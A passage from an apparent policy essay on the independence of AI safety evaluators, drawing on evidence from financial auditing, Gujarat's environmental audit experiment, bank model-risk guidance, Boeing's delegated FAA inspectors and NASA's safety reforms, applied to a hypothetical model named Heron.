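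In the reporting inequality, this kind of bias lowers p, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that her flag is right. Suppose the true figure is 47%, but she has persuaded herself it is 5%. With q at 0.2 and L at 20, the expected penalty for silence falls from 1.88 to 0.2. The company would have to raise L above 100 to make her report the flag. She would not feel she was taking a risk, because she would think she was leaving out a false alarm.

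### Experiments with auditors and volunteers

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States each read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second (p-value = 0.037; this is not the p in the inequality).

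The gap is modest, but the two groups were treated only slightly differently, since nobody had a real client to please. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that shut down after the Enron scandal. When the auditors gave their own valuations of the items in the accounts, those working for the company tended to give more favourable ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

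The auditors in that experiment earned nothing extra for being accurate. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers helped their clients, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. The researchers asked the advisers to be impartial in this estimate and offered $3 to anyone who came within $3 million of an expert panel's $14 million valuation. Sellers' advisers gave an average private estimate of $17.6 million, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

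The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. The researchers also varied how they paid advisers, offering a fixed fee, a share in the client's result, or the chance of future business from the client. The payment method made no statistically significant difference to the private estimates.

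In the third experiment, all advisers received a fixed fee. Some never met their client, some sat next to the client, and others spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Closeness to the client made no statistically significant difference, although advisers who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased. The advisers could also bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the advisers, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were close enough to win.

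These results are good evidence that taking a side can bias people's private judgement even when they would earn more by being accurate, but weaker evidence that money doesn't matter. The second experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay, and a few dollars is a poor test of how people act when their careers are at stake. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the participants faced punishment for fraud, and that some advisers may have given biased private estimates to stay consistent with what they had told their clients.

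### Penalties, disclosure and removing the conflict

Penalties work best on people who know they are hiding something. If the theory of moral seduction is right, many evaluators who soften a finding don't realise they are doing it, so a threat will change their behaviour less than we would expect from the inequality. Evaluators also face a manager's disappointment immediately, while any penalty is distant and uncertain.

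Disclosing a conflict has a similar weakness. Heron's system card could state that the evaluators' bonuses depended on the launch date, but readers would still not know how far to adjust the 66%. According to Ethical Systems' research overview *Conflicts of Interest*, disclosure is often ineffective because people find it hard to undo the effect of bad advice once they have heard it, and disclosure can even make matters worse. One possible reason, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, is that auditors who disclose a conflict may become more biased.

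Removing the conflict should help more, because it doesn't require evaluators to notice their own bias. An evaluator who has never worked towards the launch has no loyalty to it to set aside when she judges the result. The laboratory experiments support this only indirectly, since every adviser in them had a client. Evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat is more direct. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that environmental auditors there reported more truthfully after a reform of their incentives.

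Moore and colleagues (2006) accept that removing every conflict of interest would cost too much. Where a conflict remains, they suggest making professionals answer to people whose expertise the professionals respect and whose views are hard to guess. An evaluator who knows her manager wants a pass can prepare reasons for one, but if she can't tell what the person she answers to wants, she has to consider both sides.

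Nelson, a critic of the case for reform, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. How much evidence an AI company needs before making a change depends partly on how hard the change is to make and reverse. Taking the launch date out of an evaluator's bonus is easy to do and undo, so it needs less evidence than rebuilding the whole organisation.

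### Pride, fear of disaster and shares

Many evaluators take the job because they care about safety, and some will report a flag even when doing so hurts them. The inequality omits this motive. When q is 0.1, staying silent is better for the evaluator by only 0.06, so even a mild dislike of hiding a danger could change the decision. Professional pride therefore helps protect against deliberate suppression.

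Pride is less useful against a bias that the person hasn't noticed. In 2000, Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the stock market regulator, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". Moore and colleagues called such statements noble but did not consider them strong evidence of objectivity. In the later experiment with professional auditors, age and years of experience did not affect the results. Pride can also fail under open pressure. Holmstrom recalls that when schools in Atlanta were pressed to raise test scores, 178 teachers and principals corrected their pupils' answers.

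A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers, so its leaders have good reason to want accurate findings. But the people under daily pressure may have different interests. Holmstrom gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank known for its prudence, which measured its branch managers' sales every day. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. By one estimate he cites, these accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation cost far more.

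The oil company BP also had strong reasons to avoid the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Holmstrom thinks pressure on its exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one of several causes. Successful exploration is easy to measure. Briefly delaying a repair to a backup system seems to add very little risk, so people under pressure can do it many times before anything goes wrong.

Owning shares can discourage an evaluator from reporting a danger, because she loses money if her finding delays a launch as well as if the company suffers a disaster. Suppose she holds $1 million of shares, a delay would cut the price by 5%, and an accident would halve it. Her finding has a 47% chance of being right, and if it is right, the model has a 5% chance of causing an accident before she can sell. Reporting costs her $50,000. Silence costs her an average of 0.47 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $11,750. The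 shares would give her a reason to report only if a dangerous model had more than about a 21% chance of causing an accident before she could sell.

Financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, but even a clear rule needs enforcement. Bazerman and Lowenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the regulator that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had regularly broken this rule, and that few had sold the forbidden investments even after being warned that the regulator would check.

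## What financial auditing learned about independence

Financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, because investors rely on the auditors' word and can't inspect the books themselves. Most other rules on auditors' independence follow from the same reasoning. The company gains from a favourable audit, and whoever controls an auditor's pay and tenure will influence the auditor's judgement, so someone other than the company's managers should control both.

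### The argument, step by step

Most people who use a safety finding depend on it as heavily as an investor depends on an audit. Before release, outsiders have no access to Heron. Afterwards they can use only the version with safeguards, so they can't put the 200 questions to the version that hardly ever refuses. Heron's chief executive could ask for the full results but might need a specialist to explain them.

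This dependence eases after launch, when anyone can try the model. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of trouble. But public use comes too late to inform the decision to launch, and it reveals little about models used only in-house. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, noted that outside assessors still rarely covered the risks from in-house use.

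Heron's maker gains from a low score because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. But dangerous abilities can also impress customers, so a company that wants them to think its model is the best at finding security flaws may be happy to publish a high score on a hacking test. Someone judging the findings should therefore ask, for each test, which result the company would have preferred.

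The laboratory experiments with auditors and volunteers gave only weak evidence about the effect of pay. Studies of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, provide some better evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither comparison was an experiment, and Griffin and Tang's two teams may have differed in skill as well as incentives. But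 those teams worked for the same company, as evaluators and developers do at Heron's maker.

An evaluator may depend on her employer even more than an auditor depends on a client, because a large audit firm can survive losing one client, while an evaluator who loses her job loses her whole salary. But people who can test AI models for danger are scarce, and an evaluator who expects to find another job quickly has less to fear from her manager.

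The conclusion that control should lie elsewhere depends on there being someone who wants accurate findings, understands them and has time to read them. In a listed company, a few directors usually do this job. Gomez and colleagues repeat Schuett's warning that it is hard to keep anyone truly independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

Financial auditing also depends on an agreed standard, which the argument leaves out. As Schuett points out, a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with a recognised set of accounting rules, while an organisation like METR might test a model against a list of tasks. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods for AI as still "nascent". Even if a factory can choose its auditor, the law sets its pollution limit. Heron's evaluators, by contrast, chose the 70% threshold themselves, and their company could choose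 another.

Without a standard, two fully independent evaluators could look at Heron's 14 unfinished questions and reach opposite conclusions, both defensible. Independence is then more valuable, because a biased evaluator has more room to lean towards the answer her employer wants. Its benefits are also harder to demonstrate, because nobody has a correct answer to compare her finding with.

### The rules after Enron

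The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned how misleading its accounts had been. Under the Act, a public company's audit committee, a group of non-executive directors, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. An audit firm may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to a company it audits. Without this ban, the firm might check its own work, or go easy on a client to protect its other income. The partner who leads the audit must also be replaced after five years. A new partner has less reason to defend a predecessor's small concession, so the rule may interrupt the year-by-year slide into complicity that Moore and colleagues described.

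The Act also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But the company still pays its auditor, and control over the auditor passed only from the company's executives to some of its directors. Three former chairmen of the stock market regulator wanted Congress to make companies change their whole audit firm from time to time, but Congress did not do so. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

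The Institute of Internal Auditors sets separate rules for internal auditors in its current *Global Internal Audit Standards*, issued in 2024. Besides the reporting line to the board, the standards require the head of internal audit to confirm to the board at least once a year that the function is independent, and to disclose any incident that may have compromised it. Internal auditors also may not vouch for work they did in the previous 12 months, so someone who had tuned Heron's filter would have to wait a year before auditing it.

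### Effective challenge in banks

Bank regulators have dealt with a problem closer to AI testing. Banks use mathematical models to estimate their losses and set prices, and the people best able to find the flaws in a model often work for the bank that built it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how to manage this in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

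Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. The regulators thought challengers had better incentives when they were separate from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture supported criticism. Challengers also need the technical skill to analyse the model, and influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

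An evaluator at Heron's maker could have good incentives, expertise or influence and lack the others. If her bonus doesn't depend on the launch, she has good incentives, but she won't be much use if she can't recognise that the time limit in the test was too short. If she recognises it but the head of product can ignore her without giving a reason, she lacks influence. Moving her to another reporting line may improve her incentives, but it won't teach her laboratory biology, and it may reduce her influence if the developers stop listening to her.

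The regulators also warned against relying on criticism from the business managers who use a model, because these managers tend to question results that hurt their measured performance or pay and accept results that favour them. The regulators suggested reporting a range where a single number would look too precise. For Heron, the range would be 66% to 73%, which includes the threshold.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's own copy. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but words it slightly differently. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

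The regulators now put less weight on where validators sit in the organisation, writing that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". They still list misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest for banks to manage. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, a bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Heron's maker could similarly give the model to a small group of customers while the laboratory study continues.

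An AI company can borrow these ideas, but it can't present them as rules that already apply to its products. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

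### An experiment with factory auditors

The regulators based their guidance on supervisory experience and industry comments. The strongest experimental evidence about independence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollutants, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

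The High Court built safeguards into the audit system it created. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

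The three-year limit was stricter than the American rule on partners, because the whole firm had to leave. It did not prevent false reports, probably because the factory also chose the next firm. An auditor who wanted more work could benefit from a reputation for leniency.

#### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator through 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

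Under the reform, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges then visited factories unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that they might face one of these visits, which the researchers called back-checks.

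In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare audits under both systems with independent measurements.

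#### False readings just under the limit

The pollutants included particles in the smoke from factory boilers, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but back-checks found that 59% were over it.

The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. The table gives the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of it.

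| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing the readings that bunched just under the limit. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have bunched there too. A reading slightly under the limit makes a factory look compliant and probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

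Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table suggests.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed factories. The reform therefore did more than attract honest firms, because the same firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them. This strongly supports the claim that control over pay and tenure influences what auditors report.

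#### The effect on pollution

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution; the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

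The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the state regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate findings changed the factories' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. By the same logic, an AI company that protects its evaluators but routinely overrides their findings should not expect its developers to build safer models.

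Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these numbers far from definitive.

#### What an AI company can take from it

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy mattered. When it began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed too. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate after a back-check at a factory under the old system.

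The parts of the reform probably depended on one another. If nobody had repeated the measurements, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee or passed some of it back to the factory. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted business. If the fee had been too low, even an honest auditor could not have afforded the laboratory work. An AI company that only gives its evaluators a separate budget would be copying one part of the reform without knowing whether it works alone.

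Back-checks also worked well in Gujarat because both teams used the same standard procedures to measure something with a legal limit. A second team at Heron's maker could rerun the 200 questions and catch an invented score, but it would miss an unfair time limit if it used the same one. AI companies would need someone to review a test's design as well as repeat the test.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects might fade if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. In financial auditing, for example, it takes time to learn a client's books, so they suggest an assigned auditor might need to stay longer than a year.

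### Pressure on internal auditors

The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders. Internal auditors are usually employees, so their position is closer to that of most AI safety evaluators. In 2015, Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, published a study of the pressure internal auditors face. They surveyed heads of internal audit in North America and held interviews and focus groups (Wisconsin School of Business, *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*). The survey had 494 respondents (FM magazine, *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity*, 2015).

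Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of the internal auditors surveyed said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. Nearly half (49.0%) had been told to stay away from high-risk areas, and 31.5% had been told to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. The pressure ranged from cuts in staff and budgets to threats of dismissal and even physical threats.

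Telling auditors to avoid high-risk areas may do more damage than asking them to change a finding, because there is then no original finding for anyone to recover.

These numbers show that many heads of internal audit have faced such pressure, but not how often. Someone who received one improper instruction in a 30-year career counts the same as someone who receives one every month. The numbers also don't show how many people obeyed. Some requests to modify a finding may have been reasonable, because auditors make mistakes and managers sometimes spot them.

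Rittenberg also wrote about a much larger survey with a narrower question. According to the IIA's *Ethics and Pressure*, it had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, 44% of them ordinary staff. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 23% had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed was valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer.

Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29% of heads of internal audit said they had been under pressure, compared with 20% of staff. But 14% of staff declined to answer, compared with 5% of the heads, and Rittenberg suggested that some of these staff may have felt intimidated. If everyone who declined had been under pressure, the figure would be 34% for both groups. An AI company that asks its evaluators about pressure should therefore count the people who skip the question, and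 not assume that they have nothing to report.

The institute distributed the larger survey through email lists, websites, newsletters and social media, so respondents may not be typical of the profession. Even the lower estimate of 23% is high for a profession whose own standards call for direct access to the board. That access evidently doesn't stop managers from trying to change findings, but we can't tell from these surveys whether they would try or succeed more often without it.

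### When auditors fear the board

A direct line to the board can also create pressure. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management, which is the opposite of what supporters of board reporting would expect.

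The auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the audit committee than by reporting it to management. This makes sense if the committee has power over them. According to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and accompanying stock exchange rules gave audit committees substantial authority over internal audit, which may have created new threats to auditors' independence. An auditor may also find it easier to raise a suspicion with a manager, who can look into it quietly, than with directors, who may treat it as an accusation and demand proof.

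A lower rating may be no less accurate. Auditors may have been more careful with the committee because a false alarm about fraud can ruin someone's career. But such caution would be harmful at an AI company. Heron's evaluator has only a doubt to report, and she might drop it if she expects directors to demand proof.

The experiment is consistent with the results from Gujarat. The auditors there also answered to people with power over their pay, but those people were researchers who wanted accurate readings, checked them and eventually paid more for them. A company director might own shares, dislike delays or take a warning as a sign that the evaluators have failed. If Heron's evaluators reported to a board of such directors, they would be independent of the head of product but might still soften their findings to please the board.

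## Inspectors employed by the maker in aviation, spaceflight and medicines

Most of the people who check a new Boeing airliner against US safety rules work for Boeing. NASA employs the engineers who can object to its launches, and a drug company employs the staff who decide whether a batch of its tablets may leave the factory. These inspectors resemble AI safety evaluators more than outside auditors do, because the organisation that wants to release the product also pays them.

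### How Boeing came to inspect for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American aircraft design before anyone can sell it. Its staff is small, so for more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' own engineers, who know the aircraft well.

The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that delegates authority to whole organisations, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The programme let Boeing choose its own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of them and paid and supervised them all. Its managers and advisers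 also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would have fewer questions to answer.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

The FAA office that oversaw the 1,500 representatives had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers. The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the 737 MAX approached certification, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the design.

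### Four warnings that never reached the FAA

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a new flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House committee found four cases in which Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA relevant information they had about the aircraft.

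In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim, a representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and how pilots would cope. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation".

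Several representatives also knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing and the FAA were assuming that pilots would respond in four seconds, as the House committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said at its 2019 hearing, *The Boeing 737 MAX*. In the fourth case, which was less serious, a representative knew in 2017 that an alert for disagreeing sensors, which the approved design required, did not work on most of the fleet.

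The committee did not show that a manager had ordered anyone to keep quiet in these cases. No rule required the representatives to pass on a concern unless it involved a breach of the requirements, and when they raised one inside Boeing, colleagues explained it away. To go further, a representative would have had to decide that the colleagues were wrong and then find a way to reach the FAA without going through them. Heron's evaluator would face the same difficulty if her company told her to report only scores above 70%, because her 14 unfinished questions would not break any rule.

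Delegation was only one cause of the failure. US airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, with the new system already in use, and the committee accepted that it could not blame delegation for every fault in the MAX. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Boeing did not pay those specialists, but their managers could still overrule them.

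### The survey of 2016

Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure in November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of the 39% had experienced such pressure more than once.

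The committee worded its main result in three ways: that 39% "perceived potential" undue pressure, that they believed they had experienced it, and that they had experienced it. The first wording is the safest, because a survey can establish only what people perceived. The 39% also covers only those who replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, about 200 representatives the FAA relied on had perceived pressure.

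Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their two roles, since many were both Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed to the committee that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but people who understand the procedure may still be afraid to use it.

In a 2019 survey, 44% of respondents reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. About 60% of those asked responded, Boeing told Aviation Week for *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. The rise from 39% doesn't prove that pressure had grown, because the crashes may have made people more willing to report it. In the FAA's own 2021 survey, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, as Aviacionaldia reported in *FAA probing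 whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). In Boeing's 2022 survey, 49% of the engineers thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse.

### A new law and a new reporting line

Boeing had promised to protect its representatives before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, it agreed that the two most senior people in the delegated unit would not advocate for the company. But the FAA later alleged that employees in two units reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019, and it proposed a penalty of $1.07 million. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the units were at the South Carolina site where Boeing builds the 787.

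Congress passed a reform law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in December 2020. Supervisors at a maker of large aircraft can now face civil penalties if they interfere with a representative's delegated work, under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*.

The U.S. Code defines interference in two ways. The first is "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the representative improperly. A supervisor who gives a stubborn engineer a slightly lower rating would probably not meet this definition. The second is the presence of other duties that conflict with the delegated work, which requires no proof of the supervisor's intent. If Heron's maker copied the second part, it could not make its evaluator responsible for both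 a safety test and a launch deadline, even if her manager treated her well.

Boeing also separated the administration of the delegated unit from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. The 2020 law required a panel of experts to review the company's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel, which included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

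The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some representatives described changes in their managers' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for, after someone raised a concern about interference.

The new organisation chart did not show how engineers were supervised in practice. Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, could take part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.

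The expert panel found a similar problem with Boeing's reporting system. Employees doubted that its online portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the managers did not consistently enter these reports in the company's safety system. A manager could also be investigating a report from their own reporting chain. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the protections for the delegated unit were working, Boeing provided none.

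The protections also made some representatives and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with one another, and led some people to mistake heated technical arguments for interference. Developers at an AI company could similarly stop telling evaluators about changes to the model for fear of seeming to influence them.

The panel also looked at executive pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus Boeing awarded for 2022. The bonus formula gave executives little extra incentive to care about safety, though they may have cared about it for other reasons.

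The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it could identify ways managers might retaliate but not how often they did. Two months later, the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), publicly alleged that two representatives had received career-damaging performance reviews after refusing to give in to heavy pressure from Boeing. Boeing refused to give the union the report it had sent to the FAA about the case.

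### What has changed by 2026

The FAA can take back delegated work, and it has done so twice. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for only three years instead of the five Boeing wanted, according to Air Freight News.

The FAA renewed the authorisation for another three years in May 2025. *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (AirlineGeeks, 2025) reports that the agency had checked whether Boeing had policies against interference, could audit its own unit and could complete projects independently, and that it saw improvements "in most areas". The Senate Commerce Committee still cited reports of undue pressure that year, and noted that the Department of Transportation's inspector general had urged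 the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria before giving work back to Boeing.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) judged that the findings on production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It announced that Boeing would again issue them for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026, while the FAA continued its own inspections and audits.

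The alternating weeks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, because people who did not work for the maker did the same job on similar products. This comparison is better evidence than a new policy or organisation chart. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The trial also covered finished aircraft, which inspectors compare with an approved design. It did not test how Boeing's representatives would handle doubts about whether the design itself was safe, like those in the MCAS warnings.

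### NASA's silent safety programme

NASA is both the maker and, for most purposes, its own regulator, so its safety staff have no outside agency like the FAA to back them up. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers reversed the advice during a teleconference with NASA.

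The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident called one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". Witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one.

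Seventeen years later, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, and another seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding and lacked the resources to do their own detailed analysis. They could either approve the programme's conclusions or argue in a meeting against people who had more information. The safety office at headquarters reported directly to the administrator, but that did not give the safety staff working on the shuttle their own data.

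The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to depart from a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, the people trying to launch Heron would need approval from someone who gained nothing from the change to raise the threshold from 70% to 75%.

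### How NASA's technical authorities work

NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers under its chief engineer, and in 2006 moved much of it to the engineering departments at its field centres. Under this arrangement, specialists work alongside a project every day but report to someone outside it.

A project manager is responsible for cost, schedule and the success of the mission. Technical authorities in engineering, safety and crew health form a second chain of command. A project's chief engineer, for example, attends its meetings and sees its data, but the engineering department rates the engineer's work and funds the role from outside the project's budget.

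A project that wants to depart from a technical requirement needs approval from the technical authority responsible for that requirement. If some risk to people remains, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, the people who would face it or their representatives must consent, and the project manager must formally accept it. The manager therefore remains responsible for the decision even though the technical authority agreed to it.

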